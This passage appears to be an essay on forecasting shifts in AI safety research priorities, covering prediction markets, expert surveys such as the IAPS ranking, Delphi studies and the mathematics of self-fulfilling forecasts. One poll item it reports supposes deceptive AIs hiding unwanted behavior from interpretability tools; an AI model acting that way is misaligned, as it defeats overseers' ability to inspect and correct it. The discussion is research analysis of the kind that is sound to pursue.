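Other markets resolve according to what someone will believe the field should do. In one Manifold market, 22 traders bet on whether its creator would want the field to concentrate on aligning AI systems that do AI research. The price was 52% shortly before the market resolved NO. The creator called the question very hard to resolve and explained that this area could probably not absorb as many researchers as interpretability. Because this was a judgment about merit and capacity, the market could have resolved NO even if most of the field had moved into the area that year.

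*Metaculus launches Future of AI series* describes a set of forecasting questions based on ones that Arb Research identified, some of them about AI companies' safety teams. One Metaculus question, short-titled "Leading Lab No Safety", had 41 forecasters. Its 2026 part resolved Yes, and forecasters gave a 28% chance for 2030 and 20% for 2036. Questions like this are about whether companies keep safety staff at all, which affects every research direction.

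### SciCast and replication markets

SciCast, the largest attempt to forecast science with a market, opened to the public in January 2014. George Mason University ran it with funding from IARPA, the agency behind FUSE. According to IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events*, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers took part, the market covered over 700 questions, and its forecasts beat accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%. The 40% figure is the best result, and it comes from the project's funder.

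SciCast was a combinatorial market, a design that Laskey, Hanson and colleagues presented in *SciCast*. Participants in such a market can link questions and forecast one outcome on the condition that another occurs. A change in one forecast then updates the linked ones. This design would suit forecasts about a safety direction whose future depends on a known test. For example, participants could have made two forecasts of the number of SAE papers, one if SAEs beat simple methods and one if they didn't.

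SciCast's questions, however, were mainly about events. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) gives the example of whether Amazon would use drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017, which participants thought slightly more likely than not. People who forecast such events well might also be good at predicting whether a method will pass a test, but their success is weaker evidence that they can predict what thousands of researchers will choose to study.

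Replication markets have a clearer record. In these markets, researchers trade on whether a published finding will hold up when another team repeats the study. Across four projects covering 103 findings in the social and behavioral sciences, market prices correctly predicted the outcome 73% of the time. About half of the findings replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Surveys of researchers did almost as well. In a later project, neither markets nor surveys performed well.

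Replication markets show that researchers can often tell which results are fragile before anyone checks. This helps forecast failed tests, such as the one that hurt SAEs. It helps little in forecasting popularity, because a sound finding may attract no followers and a direction can keep growing after its early results fail. Changes in a field's priorities also have no set procedure or obvious end date, unlike replications, which usually finish within a year or two.

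### Thin trading and long waits

Some markets on safety research are so small that their prices reflect only a few people's opinions. Manifold's *Is superposition true?* is about the idea behind SAEs, that a model packs many separate features into a smaller set of neurons. Eight traders had put the chance at 46%, trading a total of 262 units of play money. Manifold has offered new users 1,000 units, so one newcomer could have traded more than all eight combined.

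Long horizons discourage even people who are sure of the answer. Suppose a market stands at 90% and a trader is certain the event will happen in four years. A contract bought for 90 cents will pay $1, a gain of 11%, or about 2.7% a year. The same money could earn more in markets that resolve next month, so the trader may not buy, and the price stays at 90%. Long-term forecasts on Metaculus don't tie up money, but forecasters still wait years for their scores.

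A forecasting platform may stop operating before its questions resolve. SciCast went on hiatus after IARPA's main funding ended, and its team hoped to reopen it in the fall of 2015 with a new sponsor. According to Wikipedia's *SciCast*, it still had not reopened by January 2016, nearly two years before the Amazon question was due to resolve.

### Who decides the result

Someone has to decide how a question about a research direction resolves, and the wording rarely covers every case. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how the real-money sites handle disputes. A staff member decides at Kalshi, while Polymarket leaves the decision to a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners, so each voter has a reason to guess how the others will vote. They can usually expect each other to choose the correct answer, but "Has interpretability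 lost favor?" might not have an obvious correct answer.

Manifold mostly lets whoever opened a market decide how it resolves. The creator of the Superalignment market required a breakthrough about as important for alignment as the transformer was for deep learning, admitted that this was subjective, and promised not to bet. In another market, 11 traders predicted which safety work from 2019 to 2022 the creator would rate most highly in 2025. Someone who knows the creator well may do well in such a market even if they know little about the research.

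A question about the number of papers avoids most of this if it fixes the search terms or the classifier in advance, but it is less interesting to someone like Wentworth, who wanted to know what would prove valuable. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes markets for choosing among research projects. Such markets need outcomes that can be checked and are worth caring about.

Insiders also complicate these markets. Some people who knew about a coming public statement on the risk of extinction from AI traded on Manifold before its release, which made the price more accurate but revealed the secret. In safety research, the best-informed traders would often be the people running the decisive experiment, and Nanda's team was testing SAEs while the public was forecasting the result. Insiders can also determine the outcome. Outsiders who traded on Superalignment were partly betting on a staffing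 decision that OpenAI's leaders could make at any time.

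## What do experts' judgments reveal about where the field will move?

Surveys can reach people who would never trade on a prediction market, including the researchers who run the decisive experiments. Surveys of AI safety researchers show fairly well what they favor now, but provide almost no evidence about what they will favor next, mainly because hardly anyone has asked them to predict this.

An expert could answer three different questions about a research direction:

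- Is it promising?
- Do your colleagues think it is promising?
- Will it grow?

The first question is about merit or likely results, the second is about present opinion, and only the third is about future favor. A researcher could consider AI control very promising, believe that most colleagues agree, and still expect few papers on it because few people have the necessary skills or access to models. A good version of the third question would be "What share of the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2028 will be about control?", because anyone could check the answer.

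None of the main surveys of safety researchers from 2023 to 2026 asked where the field would move. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most. McLean also told them to answer from their own view of the world and avoid deferring to others. That is a sensible way to learn what experts think is worth doing, but someone forecasting which directions will gain or lose favor would want them to consider what others are likely to do.

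### How well researchers know their colleagues

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, which does alignment research itself. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, first in the form "I think X" and later in the form "I think the community believes X". Comparing the two sets of answers shows how accurately respondents judged the community's views.

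Respondents were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical work on current kinds of models, such as removing deception or editing a model's behavior. They were less excited about getting AI to solve the problem, and least excited about theory. Their guesses about the community's ratings were close to the actual ratings.

They did much worse on other subjects:

- Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, but they thought their colleagues did.
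- They thought the community saw safety research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible, when most respondents disagreed with that view.
- They overestimated by about 2.5 times how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and underestimated the value placed on work ethic and collaboration.

Researchers may not have needed much insight to guess their colleagues' opinions of research directions well. If everyone assumed that colleagues shared their own opinions, the average guess would equal the average opinion. Researchers can also see which topics fill conferences, forums and calls for grant proposals. Views about AGI are easier to misjudge, perhaps because people who expect it soon write about it more.

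Knowing what experts think now, even perfectly, isn't enough to predict what they will think later. In spring 2024, a researcher could have known exactly how popular interpretability was without knowing that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would do badly against simpler methods a year later. Opinions would change when that result arrived, and the survey's respondents weren't asked to predict it.

If we treat the 2024 ratings as a forecast anyway, they did fairly well on interpretability, which has the most papers in the three-conference dataset, and on agent foundations, which has very few. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. But interpretability was already the largest safety subdomain in 2023 and agent foundations was already small, so a forecast of no change would have done just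 as well. Evaluations, the respondents' other favorite, attracted a lot of grant money, but evaluations of dangerous capabilities make up only a small share of conference papers.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* also forecasts that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, which would require growth of about 73% to 124% a year. But this forecast comes from analysts studying publication trends, not from a panel of safety researchers.

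### A ranking by promise

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published the most detailed ranking of safety directions. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey defines an area's promise as follows:

promise = average importance × average tractability

The average scores for importance and tractability are both out of 5, and tractability means measurable progress with another $10 million over two years. Multiplying the scores lowers the rank of an area that does badly on either one. Access control, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th.

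Respondents rated only areas in categories they knew and gave 546 assessments, about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either scale, leaving 76. The table shows the top and bottom five, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Promise | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence of abilities as models grow | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
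| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Evaluations of scheming, deception, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Monitoring and oversight of language-model agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 72 | Uses of control theory in AI safety | 8.04 | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) |
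| 73 | Model robustness and oracle protection | 8.00 | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterization | 6.67 | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) |
| 75 | Implicit bias of training algorithms | 6.22 | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) |
| 76 | Analysis of optimization and loss landscapes | 4.67 | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) |

The last three areas are all about the theory of how neural networks learn.

One more response could have changed the top of the list. If a fourth expert had given the top-ranked area a 3 for importance, its average importance rating would have fallen from 5.00 to 4.50 and its promise score to 19.13, leaving it tied for fourth place.

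Even the area with the most ratings can't be ranked precisely. Sixteen experts rated the detection of hidden or previously unmeasured abilities, and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area. A rough 95% range for its promise score, calculated from the published variances, is 17.0 to 20.2, which would rank it anywhere from about third to 16th if the other scores stayed the same. The same calculation for "feature and circuit analysis", a part of interpretability on which experts disagreed sharply, gives a range of about 5 to 17, or roughly 18th to 75th. Both calculations treat the importance and tractability scores as independent, which they probably aren't, since the same people gave both.

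The broad pattern in experts' rankings is more reliable than the exact order. Evaluations and monitoring rank near the top and learning theory near the bottom, across several areas and different groups of raters.

### The ranking and the paper counts

The closest matches between the survey's areas and the subdomains of the conference dataset look like this:

| Direction | Survey ranks of matching areas (of 76) | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
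|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2, 3, 5 | 55 |
| Monitoring | 4 | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | 7, 8, 11 | 45 |
| Control | 15 | 9 |
| Model organisms | 22 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 13, 50, 55, 60 | 657 |
| Scalable oversight | 32, 47, 63 | 164 |
| Adversarial robustness | 65 | 298 |
| Agent foundations | 53, 59 | 27 |

The highly ranked directions mostly have few papers, and those with many papers mostly have middling or low ranks. Agent foundations is the exception, with a low rank and few papers.

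This comparison tests whether the ranking matches popularity, not whether the experts gave good advice. They judged what another $10 million would achieve, and a neglected direction may be the best place to spend it. If the experts were pointing to gaps, the mismatch could even be a reason to take the ranking seriously. The comparison is also an imperfect test of growth, because the counts start in 2019 and many of the 2025 papers were already under way when the experts replied.

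A research direction can gain favor without experts rating it as especially promising, and jailbreaks are a clear example. Experts ranked defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections only 51st, even though Silva found that work on red-teaming and safeguards had grown with the spread of chat models. Someone forecasting which topics papers will cover would therefore need to know what companies will release and what students can afford to test, as well as what experts consider important.

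*From Interpretability to Control* gives paper counts for the TrustNLP workshop from after the IAPS survey. Papers on machine ethics and safety rose from three in 2025 to nine in 2026, while those on robustness and attacks stayed at eight. Explainability, which ranked 40th in the survey, had the largest increase. There are too few papers for these changes to be strong evidence about the field as a whole.

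The survey showed the most foresight about interpretability. Experts ranked "validating and applying interpretability methods" 13th, with unusually strong agreement, but ranked feature and circuit analysis 60th. Nine months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical tasks. However, only six to eight people had rated each area, and some may already have heard about the disappointing SAE results. Their ratings reflected a doubt that later became a reason for the shift, but they had not predicted the shift itself.

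### Polls in 2026

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to build compassion for all sentient beings into AI, began a series of community polls in 2026. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies* explains that people the group spoke to had "wildly different perceptions of the balance of opinions", which fits the mistakes in AE Studio's survey.

In a later round, 14 researchers privately rated 14 statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). CaML then opened those polls and one more to the public and received 1,444 votes, about 96 per poll. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84% of public voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behavior from mechanistic interpretability tools, while the researchers were almost evenly split, averaging +0.4.

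The 84% figure comes from a poll question about whether interpretability tools would fail in a particular way, so inferring that interpretability will lose favor requires an assumption about how researchers will respond. Someone who expects the tools to fail might want more research on better ones, or expect research to continue because the tools are useful for other purposes.

The two groups disagreed most about whether the next dollar should go to s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) before existential risks. Public voters averaged −1.2 and the researchers +1.2. CaML warns that its panel was probably more interested in s-risks and animal welfare than alignment researchers generally are, so a different panel of 14 could have reversed the result.

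CaML asked voters to assume that most forward-looking statements referred to the next two years. One commenter still found the statements too vague to forecast, because the commenter's answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions. The commenter recommended making the questions precise enough to publish on Metaculus, but accepted that fewer people would then take part.

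### Fifty years of Delphi forecasts

Nobody has followed expert forecasts of AI safety research for decades, but Japan has done this for science as a whole. Its government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. The first five surveys grew from 644 topics in 1971 to 1,149 in 1992. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that expert panels judged about 70% of the topics in those surveys to have come true at least partly.

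Much of that 70% consists of partial successes. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Judged in | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
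| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realized topics could have fallen even if experts didn't get worse at forecasting. Later surveys included more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on society and is harder to judge. The surveys also covered a 30-year period, so some topics still had time to be realized. A newer check, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s and early 2000s and again found about 70% at least partly realized.

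The 70% figure is a generous measure of forecasting skill. The panels did not compare the predicted dates with the actual ones, because the exact date was often hard to establish. There was also no comparison list of topics to show how many predictions made without special expertise would have come true.

Some of the failures resemble those in AI safety. In 1992 experts expected an ISDN network, an early digital telephone system, to cover almost every country by 2004, but another technology took its place. They correctly foresaw the need for worldwide digital communication but picked the wrong method, much as someone could have been right about the demand for harmful-request detectors but wrong about SAEs as the method.

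The surveys also missed surprises. In a survey completed just before Dolly the cloned sheep was announced in February 1997, experts expected livestock cloning from body cells to arrive in 2015. Yokoo blames the use of the median, which can hide a minority with better foresight. A safety survey that reported only average ratings could also hide a minority who foresaw something like emergent misalignment.

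Experts agree more after a second survey round, but not necessarily because they have learned anything about the future. Yokoo notes that some respondents adopt the mainstream view after seeing a summary of the first-round answers. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that answers converged, especially on timing, and that about 20% of topics moved to a later date. A narrow range of answers after two rounds can therefore partly reflect conformity, and make experts seem more confident than they are.

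These surveys mostly forecast results, but the choice of topics also shows what was in favor. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched every survey for topics that mention AI:

| Survey year | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The counts follow AI's booms instead of preceding them. The count for the earlier boom peaked in 1992, shortly before a long decline, and the 2010 survey had no AI topics at the start of the next boom. A forecast of AI's popularity based on these lists would have been wrong at both turning points, although a keyword search can miss relevant topics under other names, and the panels chose their topics a few years before publication.

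### A closer test from conservation

Conservation scientists have come closer to asking which issues will gain attention. In 2009, a group listed 15 little-known issues that might have large effects on biodiversity. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) checked how each had developed in scientific papers and the news. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

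Eleven of 15 is a good result for obscure topics, but the team was reviewing its own list, and the score doesn't count important issues missing from that list. A similar exercise for AI safety could ask experts to name small research directions likely to grow, then compare their choices with similar directions they did not name to provide a base rate.

*Ten‐year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* revisits a list from 2008. It uses a questionnaire and a literature review to compare the questions experts consider relevant with those that received research. The same method would suit the IAPS ranking, because it already has fixed descriptions of each area.

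### Who answers, and what they have at stake

O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area. These researchers know the subject, but many have careers that depend on it. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether respondents favored their own work. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. This may reflect real opportunities, or it may be because people were mostly rating subjects they had chosen to study.

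Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found that people who rated themselves as top experts in German and Austrian Delphi surveys tended to be too optimistic, partly because they were involved in the work and underestimated the difficulty of putting it into practice. The bias was stronger in business than in universities or government. Tichy recommended mixing specialists with people who have other kinds of knowledge, rather than excluding them.

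Self-interest doesn't always lead to high ratings. The 10 or so respondents who rated causal incentives, a theoretical area, gave it only 2.9 on both scales. But because different people rated different areas, the IAPS ranking partly reflects how optimistic each group is. If evaluation researchers are more optimistic about their work than theorists are about theirs, evaluations will rank higher even if the two areas are equally promising. Having some people rate a common set of areas would show how much these differences in optimism affect the ranking.

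Most respondents in the AE Studio sample were under 30, only about 40% had spent two or more years in the field, and nearly all had come through one forum. McLean's interviews included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), although many interviewees criticized it. Low enthusiasm for theory in these samples could partly reflect who was missing.

A large survey of experts is also less informative than its size suggests, because experts read the same papers, work for related organizations and react to the same new models. In McLean's interviews, Daniel Filan recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. They now expect it to resemble a language model, and Filan wondered whether they were making the same mistake. Surveying more people during the excitement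 about AlphaGo would mostly have produced the same answer.

A standard formula shows how quickly this limits a survey. If *n* experts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent experts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, ten experts count as 2.7 independent ones, 53 as 3.2, and 125 as 3.3. Adding more experts can't raise the number above 3.3. Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of safety research, because that would require a set of forecasts and their outcomes.

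## How can a published forecast change what it predicts?

The tests described so far scored forecasts as if publishing them had no effect on the outcome. That assumption is safe for storms, but researchers and funders can read a forecast about their own field and act on it. Forecasts that affect their own outcomes are called reflexive. A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. An accurate forecast is usually still possible, but its accuracy is weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the field.

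### From bank runs to a fixed point

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The rumor causes the failure, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. Merton warned of a "reign of error", because whoever starts such a rumor can point to the failure as proof that they were right all along. In a footnote, he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior in a way that prevents the prophecy from coming true.

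Merton's definition covers only beliefs that start out false, but a forecast that interpretability will grow may already be partly right and become more so once people read it. A more useful question is therefore how much publication changes the probability of the outcome. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) also frames the problem in terms of probability.

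In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). The forecaster could correct for people's reaction, but people would then react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end.

Two papers answered this argument in 1954. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, which can lead voters to switch to the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which can't affect anything because nobody else hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Both papers found that a correct public prediction exists under fairly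 general conditions.

At least one forecast of a direction's share will be accurate even after people react to it, provided that small changes in the forecast don't make the resulting share jump. This can be shown on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting share on the vertical axis, both from 0% to 100%. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the forecast equals the outcome. The response curve starts on or above the diagonal because the share can't be below 0%, and it ends on or below the diagonal because the share can't be above 100%. An unbroken curve must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast where it does is called a fixed point.

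"Without lifting the pencil" is the continuity assumption that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. The argument shows only that an accurate forecast exists, not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know the whole response, including how much people will believe the forecast.

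### A direction's share as an example

Suppose a direction's share of safety papers next year depends on the published forecast *f*:

share = *a* + *b* × *f*

Here *a* is the share if readers expected nothing of the direction, and *b* is the number of percentage points the share moves for each point of the forecast. If *a* is 6% and *b* is 0.4, an accurate forecast must satisfy *f* = 6% + 0.4 × *f*. The only solution is *f* = 6% ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 10%, which is 4 percentage points above *a*.

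If a forecaster announces 8%, the share will be 6% + 3.2% = 9.2%. The forecast is 1.2 points too low, partly because announcing it raised the share. A forecast of 6% would be 2.4 points too low, because the share would then be 8.4%.

The sign of *b* depends on who reads the forecast. Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect traffic are hermits. Similarly, a student who chooses interpretability because the jobs will be there is a tracker, while a researcher who avoids it because others will run the obvious experiments first is a hermit. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, attributes the underdog effect among voters to concern for fairness, but a researcher who seeks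 a neglected area may expect to achieve more there.

If hermits dominate, *b* is negative. Let *a* be 14% and *b* be −0.4. The accurate forecast is again 10%, because 14% ÷ 1.4 = 10%. Announcing 14% is self-defeating, because people who expect a crowd go elsewhere and the share falls to 8.4%. Announcing 8% also fails, because it makes the area look neglected and the share rises to 10.8%.

A forecaster could try to reach the accurate figure by trial and error, announcing each year the share that the last forecast produced. The table shows what would happen if *a* and *b* stayed the same, and adds a case with a much stronger reaction against crowding.

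| | *a* = 6%, *b* = 0.4 | *a* = 14%, *b* = −0.4 | *a* = 25%, *b* = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecast | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share after a forecast of 8% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Share after forecasting that result | 9.7% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| Share after forecasting the new result | 9.9% | 10.1% | 16.8% |

In the last column, each correction makes the next error larger, although a forecast of 10% would still be exactly right if somebody announced it. Grunberg and Modigliani's *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) defends their theorem on this point against a philosopher who had read it as claiming that a forecaster who keeps correcting will eventually catch up with the public. The theorem is about whether an accurate forecast exists, not whether repeated corrections would reach it.

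### Two accurate forecasts, or none

The response need not be a straight line. Students and funders may ignore a direction until it seems likely to become large, then move into it together. This produces an S-shaped curve, such as:

share = 4 + 16 ÷ (1 + e^(12 − *f*))

with both the share and *f* in percentage points.

| Forecast | 4% | 8% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 16% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
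| Resulting share | 4.0% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 15.7% | 19.7% | 20.0% |

Forecasts of 4%, 12% and 20% would all be accurate if published, for the same direction in the same year. The 12% forecast is unstable, though, since announcing 11% leads to a share of 8.3%. Near 4% and 20%, small changes in the forecast hardly affect the resulting share. A trusted forecaster could therefore publish an accurate forecast of either 4% or 20%, and that choice would determine whether the direction became minor or major.

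If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose a funder supports a direction only if its forecast share is below 10%, because it considers anything larger well covered. The direction's share will be 13% with the funder's grants and 7% without them. Any forecast below 10% then leads to a share of 13%, and any forecast of 10% or more leads to 7%, so every forecast is wrong by at least three percentage points.

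Some critics think this problem undermines the whole argument. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow wrote that the theorem behind Simon's proof "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He is right mathematically, since papers and grants come in whole numbers. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of each decision. In a literature of 1,000 papers, one paper is a tenth of a percentage point. Some forecast will be nearly exact if the share depends on many separate choices, but there may be none if it depends on one large grant with a cutoff. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* objects that Simon's proof rests less on mathematics than on assumptions about society. This is true of the continuity assumption, which no theorem can establish for a community of researchers.

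According to Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, most self-defeating cases still have at least one correct public prediction. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct prediction might not exist unless it was based on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy was otherwise well behaved.

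*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that a forecaster who knows exactly how readers will react should correct for the reaction in full, but one who doesn't will generally do best with a biased forecast. In the share example, suppose *a* is again 6%, but *b* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 9%, rather than the 10% implied by the average *b* of 0.4. The share will then be either 7.8% or 11.4%, for an average of 9.6%. The best forecast is therefore too low on average, because a higher one would risk a larger miss if readers responded weakly.

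### What accuracy can and can't show

A forecast of 10% comes true in each column of the earlier table, although the shares would have been 6%, 14% and 25% if nobody had held any expectations. Someone who saw only the forecast and the result could not tell whether the forecaster had helped the direction, held it back or had no influence. The S-shaped curve shows this even more clearly, because a forecaster who picked 20% at random and was believed would have a perfect record.

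An accurate reflexive forecast therefore doesn't show that its prediction would have come true without it. *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias* (Cejka, 2022) describes the same danger in social science, where such a prediction can appear to confirm a false theory. A forecaster could also correctly see that a direction was heading for 14%, say so, and look wrong because researchers stayed away in response.

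Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved a stronger version of this result. By using some randomness and learning from enough past outcomes, the forecaster can nearly always find forecasts that are right on average, even if the response has jumps. In the example of the funder with a 10% cutoff, suppose the forecaster announces 10% half the time and slightly less the other half. The share is then 7% half the time and 13% the other half. Both the forecasts and the shares average about 10%, but every forecast is three points off and doesn't help readers tell which outcome to expect. Perdomo shows that forecasts can meet a demanding version of this standard and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

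The small number of outcomes is also a practical limit. In Perdomo's result, the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. A company that predicts loan defaults sees thousands of outcomes a year, while a forecaster of annual shares sees one for each research direction.

To tell whether a forecast influenced an outcome or just predicted it correctly, someone needs to know what would have happened without the forecast. Merton made this kind of comparison with trade unions in the United States. Many white unionists excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers, which left those workers with few jobs other than strikebreaking. Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black workers, which showed that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking. A comparable test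 for research would need similar directions with and without published forecasts.

### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers took up the problem because many companies use predictions to make decisions and then train the next model on the results. A bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of such cases, in which the data depend on the predictor in use.

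This leads to two standards for a good predictor. A predictor is stable if no alternative would have done better on the data that followed the predictor's release. It is optimal if it has the lowest error when every predictor is judged on the data its own release would produce. A stable predictor looks best in hindsight, but releasing another might have led to a world that was easier to predict.

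Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to research directions. Suppose half of all directions have had a recent success. If the forecaster gives every direction a 50% chance of gaining share, 70% of those with a recent success and 30% of the others gain share. Raising or lowering a forecast from 50% raises or lowers the true chance by a fifth as much.

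| | Forecast after a success | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable predictor | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal predictor | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The other directions mirror these figures, with a stable forecast of 25% and an optimal forecast of 17%. The stable forecast matches the probability that results from publishing it. The optimal one is more than six points too extreme but still has a lower error, because more extreme forecasts push the probabilities of outcomes further from 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve a low error, learning (fitting the world as it is) and steering (moving the world toward something easier to predict). In the linear share example, a forecast of 10% is both stable and optimal because it has no error.

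Many developers respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting the predictor again on whatever followed its last release. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable predictor if

ε < γ ÷ β

The symbol ε measures how much the data change when the predictor changes. The proof requires the error to be a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the predictor's settings. The symbol γ measures how sharply the error rises as those settings move away from their best values, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the data or the settings change.

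For the share example with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of *b*, so the condition holds when *b* is between −1 and 1. This explains the earlier table. When *b* is 0.4 or −0.4, each round leaves 40% of the previous distance from 10%, so the forecasts settle. When *b* is −1.5, each round multiplies the distance by 1.5, so they move further away. The S-shaped curve also breaks the condition, because its slope is 4 near 12%. Retraining on that curve can still settle, but it ends near 4% if the first forecast is 11% and near 20% if the first forecast is 13%.

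A stable predictor, one that retraining can settle on, is close to the optimal predictor when the response to predictions is weak, but can be far from it when the response is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the worst predictor available. Anyone who looked only at the data from that predictor's own release would see no reason to change it.

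### How forecasts could move research

In research, *b* would combine several reactions with different speeds and sometimes opposite signs.

A published forecast can raise or lower a direction's funding. A funder may support the direction because it expects the field to need it, or avoid it because it expects others to pay. Papers appear well after the grants that pay for them, so a forecast one year ahead would have little chance of fulfilling itself through grants.

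Hiring and students' choices have longer-lasting effects. A university that creates a post in scalable oversight, or a student who starts a doctorate in it, has committed to the subject for years. Students have good reason to be trackers because they need supervisors and, later, jobs. Once they have learned a direction's methods, they are likely to keep publishing in it even if the forecast that attracted them had no basis.

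Reviewers could change the count much faster. A reviewer who believes a topic is rising may recommend accepting a borderline paper because it seems timely, or recommend rejecting it because they are tired of the topic. Either decision changes the number of conference papers without changing how much research is done. Authors can also describe the same project in more fashionable terms, and the classifier behind the three-conference dataset might then assign the paper to a different direction.

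Researchers' reactions to a forecast may also change as a direction grows. Newcomers may welcome early growth because it brings mentors, tools and an audience. Later, they may worry that someone else will publish first. A forecast of growth could therefore be self-fulfilling for a small direction and self-defeating for a large one. A forecast that raises one direction's share also lowers the share of others, including some for which other people may have published forecasts.

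### More papers don't make a claim true

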